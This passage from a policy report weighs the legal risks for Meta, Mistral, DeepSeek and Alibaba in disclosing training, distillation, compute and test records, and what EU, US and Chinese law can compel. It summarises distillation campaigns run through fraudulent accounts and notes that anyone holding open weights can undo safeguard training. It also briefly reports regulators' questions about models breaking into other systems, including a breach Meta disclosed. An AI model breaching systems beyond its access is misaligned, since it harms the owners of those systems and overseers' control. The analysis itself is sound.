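In June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training. He found its use of the books "highly transformative" and the authors' evidence of harm inadequate, but stressed that he had not declared such training lawful in general, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. He left open the claim that Meta had distributed the books by uploading them. Meta now argues that the uploading was also fair use because BitTorrent uploads automatically during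 a download, according to TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*.

On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download the LibGen and Anna's Archive collections or to use BitTorrent for them. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it has since deleted. The order covers the Kadrey case and four related suits (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the uploading claims for 25 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order*, 2026). Textbook authors filed another proposed class action against Meta in July 2026 (Berg, *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*, 2026).

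Three years after suing Meta, the writers needed court orders to find out who at the company had made these decisions. A panel that asked for the same information could not get a court order, and Meta's lawyers would expect the writers to use whatever the company told the panel in their lawsuit. Competitors give Meta little reason to withhold the information, since they can read the court filings.

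Closed developers face the same risk. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over about 482,000 pirated works, roughly $3,000 each, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The court had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a central library was not. A developer's legal risk therefore depends heavily on where it got its data.

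Publishing the weights may add to the legal risk. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Meta gave its models extra training to stop them memorising and reproducing too much text. Anyone with the weights can try to undo that training and search the models for long passages from particular books, without asking Meta or facing the limits of a commercial service.

### Distillation: accusations against Chinese developers

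Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic and most other leading closed developers forbid customers from training rival models on their outputs, and Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China. A rival's training record that listed Claude's answers would therefore be evidence of a breach of contract. In 2026, American companies and officials also made such training a national security issue.

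OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. It also said Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get round its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude.

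Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. DeepSeek's share was about 1%. Anthropic says many of DeepSeek's requests drew out step-by-step reasoning or graded answers. These are useful in the later stages of training, where fairly few examples can change a model a lot, so the number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained.

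In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of these companies' development and describes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

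Part of the agencies' account cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that they say Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but a panel should not repeat the details without seeing the evidence behind them.

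The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Its denial to *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 covered only R1 and OpenAI's reasoning examples, not Claude or later models. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's commerce ministry has responded instead. It called the US claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

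The US agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. These defences may be working. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of such defences. If so, Z.ai had been counting on other companies' outputs. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

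Anthropic can tell from its logs who sent requests to Claude, but not whether anyone trained a model on the answers. Only the accused developer's training records could settle that. An innocent developer could clear itself only by revealing its whole mix of training data. The records might also contain web pages written by other companies' models, as DeepSeek's did, and accusers could cite those. A refusal to share these records is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

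### Computing records and export controls

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A complete record of a Chinese developer's computing power would list the type and number of chips, where they were and who owned them, and could be used as evidence against the developer or its suppliers. DeepSeek has voluntarily disclosed its use of the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules at the time, but it has not confirmed using anything newer.

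In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These were then Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the US does not allow the company to sell them to China. The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use, but declined to say how the government got this information. DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

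Nine months later, outsiders looked for such signs in the weights. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random starting numbers, and traces of them can survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. For DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips. The traces show how a company created the starting numbers, so they support, but don't prove, the claim that it also trained on Blackwell.

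Training on Blackwell chips would not prove smuggling either. The Hindustan Times article *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that for years Washington let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. DeepSeek's records could show whether it rented the chips lawfully or had them in China. In this case releasing the weights increases the legal risk, because outsiders could not have run the test on a closed model. That risk also gives a developer with something to hide a reason to remove the evidence from its weights or keep them private.

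Renting has since become sensitive too. A US rule took effect on 19 November 2026 that BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presented as a way to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip restrictions through data centres in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips used to train models for Chinese companies, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

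Suppliers must also gather information about a foreign data centre's customers. The regulator treats a data centre's failure to provide this information as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese developer that told a panel where it trained a model might therefore expose its supplier and lose access to that computing capacity. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing, according to sources cited by The Business Times.

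Alibaba has already faced some of the consequences. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List, which bars a company from buying advanced American technology without a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" of chip smuggling but did not detail any violation by Apex. Apex had provided millions of dollars to Megaspeed, a cloud company under US investigation that had rented Alibaba access to chips. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

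DeepSeek is not on the US blacklist so far. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a US interagency panel approved adding it, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A computing record that confirmed the official's account would strengthen the case for adding DeepSeek.

### Personal data

Training text taken from the web contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details. European law gives people rights over this information, including, in some circumstances, the right to have a company erase it. A developer can delete a person's details from its servers, but not from downloaded copies of a model that memorised them. A detailed list of training data could therefore prompt erasure requests that an open-weight developer cannot fully meet.

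A developer that gives a panel raw logs of users' conversations may also break its own privacy promises or the law. Anonymised totals largely avoid this problem, but they leave out details that help investigators understand a particular case. Closed developers face the same limits on sharing their logs.

### Test results as evidence of what a developer knew

A test record can create a legal risk even if the company broke no rule in running the test. In many legal systems, someone who sues a company for carelessness has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a developer's staff find that its model can break into hospital computers once its refusals are removed, and the company releases the weights anyway. If someone then uses a copy to attack a hospital, the test report will be far more useful to the hospital's lawyers than a general warning that AI can be dangerous.

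Meta's messages about pirated books show how internal doubts become evidence. *Judge: Pirate libraries may have profited from Meta torrenting 80TB of books* reports that Judge Chhabria considered the company's choice of shadow libraries relevant to whether it had acted in bad faith. He did not rule on safety tests, but a cautious lawyer could, by analogy, advise staff to write less down or not to run a test whose result might be embarrassing, which would leave a panel with no record to request.

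The legal risk is arguably greater for open-weight developers. A closed developer that admits a fault can correct it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and cite the correction in its defence. An open-weight developer would be admitting to a danger that it can't remove from copies already in use, and malicious users could learn from the admission which model to download. People could sue over new harm for as long as those copies circulate.

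This argument is much weaker before release, when the developer can still fix the model or withhold the weights. A court might also put most of the blame on whoever removed the safeguards, but the developer would find that defence harder to use if its own tests had shown how cheaply others could remove them.

Withholding evidence of a fault can also create liability. In many countries, a manufacturer that discovers a danger after a sale has a duty to warn customers, though it is less clear how far that duty applies to a model that people download for free. A warning is often the only protection the developer can still offer, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. An inference host that learns of a fault can filter requests or stop selling the model, and a business can add checks or switch to another model.

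The reply works best when users want the fault fixed. If DeepSeek found that its model obeyed instructions hidden in emails, nearly everyone who ran the model would benefit from knowing. If it found that the model could help make a biological weapon, a public warning would help hosts and governments but also attract people who wanted to make one. The developer could then warn hosts and governments privately and publish only the general finding.

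A developer that tells a panel about a danger in confidence creates proof that it knew of the danger, without warning anyone who runs the model. Legally, this could be worse for the developer than either publishing or staying silent. The problem would be smaller if the developer warned the main hosts at the same time, or if the panel asked for results before the weights came out.

### How the four developers compare

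The table covers the risks that differ most between the companies. All four also hold personal data in their logs, since they run their own services.

| Record | Meta | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: copyright | High; several lawsuits are under way | Moderate; European authors can sue, and EU law requires a public summary of training data | Lower; foreign claimants would struggle to get records from China | Lower at home, but it has more business abroad that courts can reach |
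| Training data: distillation | Low; the US agencies do not name it | Low; the US agencies do not name it | High; OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies accuse it | High; Anthropic and US agencies accuse it |
| Computing power | Low; it can buy advanced chips legally | Low; it can buy advanced chips legally | High; a US official alleges that it used banned chips | High; a subsidiary is on the Entity List |
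| Test results | High; American courts can order it to produce them | Moderate; it also sells to businesses that could sue | Lower in court, but a bad result could support US restrictions | Similar to DeepSeek, with more customers abroad |

These ratings are judgements based on the public allegations and on where each company operates. A request for a list of training data would worry Meta's lawyers because of the books in it, and DeepSeek's lawyers because of text from Claude or GPT models. Meta has little legal reason to withhold its computing records, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have a strong one.

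Mistral is the least exposed of the four developers to the disputes over distillation and chips, yet it scored lowest among them in the 2025 transparency index. Legal risk therefore doesn't convincingly explain why it discloses so little. Ordinary commercial secrecy is a more likely reason, since the index scored one of its closed models.

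## Who can require evidence from each developer?

The writers suing Meta obtained its internal messages because a court could order the company to produce them. Courts do this only at the request of a party to a lawsuit, and only for records relevant to the dispute. A regulator can ask about a model before it has harmed anyone. The strongest legal route to an AI developer's records is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces against developers of general-purpose models. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that offer a model there, including as a download.

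### What the AI Act asks of open-weight developers

These developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The table draws on the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* and the guidance in its *General FAQ*. A model has "systemic risk" if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Private weights or a restrictive licence | Free and open-source licence | Systemic risk, open or closed |
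|---|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation on training and test results for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
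| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

Open-source developers are exempt from the duties in the first row, which cover much of what a panel would want to see. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, explains that a developer is already fairly transparent if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties on those subjects remain. An open licence does not exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk from any duty.

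Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the Commission adds that the developer must not charge for it. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 have permissive licences and probably qualify. Meta's Llama licences restrict use, and Mistral released Large 2 for research and requires a separate licence for commercial use. Alibaba's reported plan to take a share of large users' revenue would probably disqualify its next open Qwen model.

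The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. By DeepSeek's account, V3, the base model of R1, has 37 billion parameters in use at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

a third of the threshold. The later training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much computing again to cross the line. Even a model as capable as R1 can therefore stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities.

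Developers have to tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it has. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion parameters in use at a time, so it would cross after about 40 trillion training tokens, but only Meta knows how many it used. In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

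People who alter a model rarely take on these duties. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy takes on the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Even then, they need to document only their own changes.

### How the EU's scientific panel can obtain evidence

The EU has its own scientific panel, which can prompt a legal demand for evidence. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Yoshua Bengio belongs to this panel and both international ones.

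If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to agree. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

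The panel can also ask for information without raising an alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it submits a reasoned request, which the Commission may pass on to the developer if the request is proportionate and the panel needs the information for its work. The developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. The Commission can act on its own initiative too. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model. It can request access to the source code and appoint members of the panel as testers.

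The experts can already test an open-weight model themselves and put the results in an alert, so the right to demand access for testing adds little. The right to demand records is much more useful, but the exemption weakens it for ordinary open-source models, whose developers are not required to write the technical documentation. The Commission would have to ask for whatever else it needs to check these developers' remaining duties, which mostly concern copyright.

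The European Commission's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025) lets only the expert leading the work and the contributors see evidence that the panel obtains this way, and only for a limited time. All 60 panel members have signed confidentiality declarations. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel but could not share a developer's test results from Brussels with it, so the UN panel would benefit only from what the EU decided to publish.

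### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so the limit is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies people already have.

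The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

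Developers of the most advanced models received one set of questions, about how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. These questions suit closed developers better, because an open-weight developer has no secret weights to protect and can't monitor downloaded copies. An open-weight developer is most likely to reveal something new when answering the question about outside testers.

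The other set concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received this set. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later gave figures of about 10 companies for the safety questions and about 20 for copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports more than 30 for both sets together, which fits her figures better.

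The Commission has not published the recipients' names. Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some unnamed Chinese companies. Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among the recipients. None of this establishes that any of the four developers compared here was a recipient. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies. If that is accurate, most recipients replied, perhaps including the Chinese ones.

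The requests are legally binding but fairly mild. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a simple request under other parts of the Act, but developers of general-purpose models must answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. The Commission can also fine a company for a false or misleading answer, which gives it an advantage over a panel that must rely on a company's unverified statements.

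By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had broken into other systems, whether any of these incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk's summary does not mention Meta, which disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. The Commission may have questioned Meta privately or thought its incident less serious.

### Few large developers publish adequate data summaries

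The only disclosure that the Act requires from every developer of a general-purpose model is a public summary of its training content, which should state in a standard format where the data came from. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding only five summaries to assess. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss universities' Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

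None of the leading developers had published a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues name OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had not, and suggest that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. Five summaries are a small sample, and the Mozilla Foundation, which funded the research and employs Gahntz, campaigns for this kind of disclosure. Still, Euractiv found in August that many developers had published little or no information, and the Commission evidently agreed, since it wrote to about 20 of them.

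Small teams did the work that the largest companies did not, so its difficulty can't be the main obstacle. An honest summary from Meta would have to mention the sources whose use it is now defending in court.

The law gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 4, Medium 3, R1 and Qwen 3, the four models the transparency index scored in 2025 for the companies compared here. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models three days after the cut-off, so they got no extra time. A panel that wants to know where R1's training data came from may therefore have to wait until 2027, and will then get only a summary.

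### Mistral signed the Code and Meta refused

Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, so its offices, staff and money are clearly within the Commission's jurisdiction. According to Arab48, Mistral signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Independent experts wrote the Code, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

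The Code's first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models in general, and its third, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the third chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each such model's risk assessment and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for this, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

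For a Mistral model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have the risk assessment before anyone can download the weights. A panel would want this order of events but can't require it. For Mistral's smaller models under open licences, the Office would have only the copyright policy and the public summary. Mistral Large 4 remains closed for now, so Mistral must provide full documentation for it, whatever its risk.

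Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way that the Commission judges adequate. Muse Spark Open came out in October 2026, so it has no transitional period if Meta offers it in the EU. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to Meta because it has an advertising business in Europe.

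Meta could also argue that EU evidence requirements do not cover its Llama 4 models because it never put them on the EU market. Its terms deny a licence to people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, though Europeans may use products that others build with the models. The weights can still reach Europe through people who ignore the terms.

Meta is also subject to American state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not exempt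 open-weight models. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so Meta's breach of another company's systems would probably not have qualified on that ground. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so an international panel would see only the anonymised annual summaries that the office publishes.

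### Does EU law reach DeepSeek and Alibaba?

On paper, the European Union can require evidence from both OpenAI and DeepSeek, since both offer models to people in the EU through downloads and their own services. The EU also added 38 staff to the AI Office to supervise companies ranging from start-ups to these two developers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

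Alibaba has a lot of business in Europe that the European Commission can threaten. It sells cloud services from data centres in Germany and owns AliExpress, a shopping site that the Commission already supervises under a different law. In June 2025 the Commission made a set of promises from AliExpress legally binding, so Alibaba already has lawyers who deal with the Commission. Its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, has private weights and so gets no open-source exemption.

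DeepSeek has a much smaller presence in Europe, and the EU AI Act's open-source exemption makes it harder to reach. A developer outside the EU normally appoints a representative there who can answer to the AI Office. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, they must resign and tell the Office why (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A foreign developer of open-source models without systemic risk doesn't need a representative, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about R1. If training V4 Pro took more than 10²⁵ operations, DeepSeek would need a representative for that model, but it would first have to report passing that threshold.

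European businesses that build on a model can also complain about its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that bought access to a closed model could complain about missing documentation, but one that downloaded R1 could not, because DeepSeek is not required to give it any.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

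Two data-protection cases from early 2025 are the best evidence of how DeepSeek responds to foreign regulators. They concerned its chatbot and users' data, and arose under privacy laws older than the AI Act.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, in Hangzhou and Beijing, 20 days to answer questions about their data. It asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information they had used to train the system and, if they had collected data from websites, how they had informed the people concerned. A panel might ask similar questions about training data, and the Garante could punish the companies for refusing to answer.

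The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. On 30 January the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians were plainly using the chatbot. The same day the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

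The order hindered DeepSeek's service in Italy but did not produce the evidence. DeepSeek published no answer to the question about training data, and Italians could still download the R1 weights, which the order did not cover. In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from Germany or meet the legal conditions for sending data to China. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as unlawful.

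DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with a different Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve those warnings. DeepSeek had said European law did not apply to it, but within a year it accepted obligations under Italian consumer law. However, warnings are easy to add and reveal nothing about how DeepSeek trained its models.

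South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its own questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted in mid-February that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and agreed to suspend new downloads of its app while the commission investigated. People who already had the app could keep using it.

The investigators reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to three companies in China and one in the United States. It had also sent what users typed into the chatbot to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek told the commission that it had used the subsidiary's services to improve security and the app itself, and that it had stopped sending the text on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred text deleted and to publish its privacy policy in Korean.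 DeepSeek accepted, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

Both authorities could keep new users from getting the app, so that power alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek replied to them differently. The Korean commission offered a clear way back. DeepSeek answered its questions, corrected faults and returned to the app stores within about ten weeks. DeepSeek also had a little longer to find lawyers in the Korean case, since it had replied to Italy within two days, in the week that R1 made it famous. Whatever the reason, a foreign regulator did get non-public evidence from DeepSeek and published part of it, though the evidence was about a service that DeepSeek ran and wanted to continue. Neither regulator got an account of R1's training or safety tests, and the Korean case was not about those.

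### What Chinese developers report at home

Chinese law already requires disclosure, but to Chinese authorities. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Article 19 of the rules requires providers to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works when officials inspect a service.

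A 2024 technical standard gives some idea of what the assessment covers. A company has to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of this concerns political and illegal content, so a panel would learn less from the records about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The rules don't apply to companies that only research and develop models without offering a service to the mainland public. Publishing weights alone may therefore not trigger an assessment, though DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots do. Tse and colleagues mention that TC260, the national committee that wrote the technical standard, has also recommended that developers of open models work with open-source communities on clearer rules for disclosing risks. This recommendation is not binding and concerns disclosure within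 China's own ecosystem.

The Chinese government therefore has the right to see records that the Commission can only request from abroad. Article 19 also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. If the government gave a panel aggregate findings from its assessments, the panel might learn more than it would by asking each company, but it would be relying on the government's summary of what the companies reported.

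### Would Chinese law let them answer a foreign panel?

Several Chinese laws limit what companies can send abroad, and the limits depend on the recipient and the type of record. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious. The European Commission could well count as a law-enforcement body when it sends a request under the AI Act. The ban's wording does not cover the UN panel or the group behind the *International AI Safety Report*, because neither enforces any law.

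The same law requires a security assessment before a company exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked. Rules from March 2024 narrowed this in practice, so that a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering that kind of data. Ordinary test scores, or descriptions of how a developer filtered its training data, would not obviously count as important data. Users' conversations are harder to export because the Personal Information Protection Law restricts the export of personal data.

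Since September 2021, China's rules on software vulnerabilities have explicitly forbidden anyone to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker of the product. Z.ai could tell a foreign maintainer about a flaw in the maintainer's own software, but could not give a panel its list of undisclosed flaws. It could probably share counts of these flaws by type and severity.

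China's restrictions on state secrets are the hardest to predict. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, and government bodies decide what is secret. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", which is a broad category. A developer that works for the government or the army would face more legal risk than one that sells only to consumers.

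None of these provisions is a general ban on Chinese companies answering a UN panel. Their effect in practice is mostly conjecture. A cautious company would probably ask officials before sharing anything unpublished, and officials could discourage it without citing a law. American accusations of distillation and chip smuggling make that more likely. But DeepSeek answered *Nature*'s reviewers and the Korean commission, so Chinese law has not stopped it from giving foreigners unpublished information. It is not known whether DeepSeek asked permission first.

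### How governments voted on the UN panel

A panel without legal powers depends partly on whether governments encourage their companies to help it. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on appointing its members. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). China and the European countries voted in favour.

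The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the UN's role in governing AI, and the vote does not bar Meta from helping the panel. Still, helping would win Meta no favour in Washington and might attract criticism.

China's vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because supporting a panel that relies on existing research commits a government to very little, and Beijing did not promise access to its companies' records. The vote does make it easier for DeepSeek or Alibaba to cooperate without seeming to defy their government. For a company that would consult officials anyway, that may matter more than the text of the data laws.

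A government cannot simply use its powers on the panel's behalf. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way, which protects the panel's judgement but leaves the panel with no formal way to ask the French government or the EU to insist if Mistral refuses a request.

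## What leverage remains once the weights are public?

Someone with no legal right to a developer's records can still press for them by controlling something the developer needs. For a closed developer, that is usually users' access to its service. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted and later gave the public a weaker version (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A government could threaten to block such a service until the company answered its questions. The same threat is weaker against an open-weight developer because copies of its model stay in use.

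A developer has reason to give in to a threat if

p × L > c,

where L is what it would lose, p is the chance that the other side carries out the threat, and c is the cost of disclosing the evidence. Publishing the weights lowers L, because the developer has already gained publicity and users from the release. It may raise p, because a government hesitates to block a service that its hospitals and businesses rely on, and hesitates less if they can get the same model elsewhere.

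A chokepoint is a place where someone can cut off the use of a model or attach conditions to it. Five chokepoints matter after an open-weight release.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Who else a cut-off would hurt | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own apps and paid interface | The developer; regulators and app stores can block them | Few people, if other hosts sell the same model | Strong only if the developer depends on this income |
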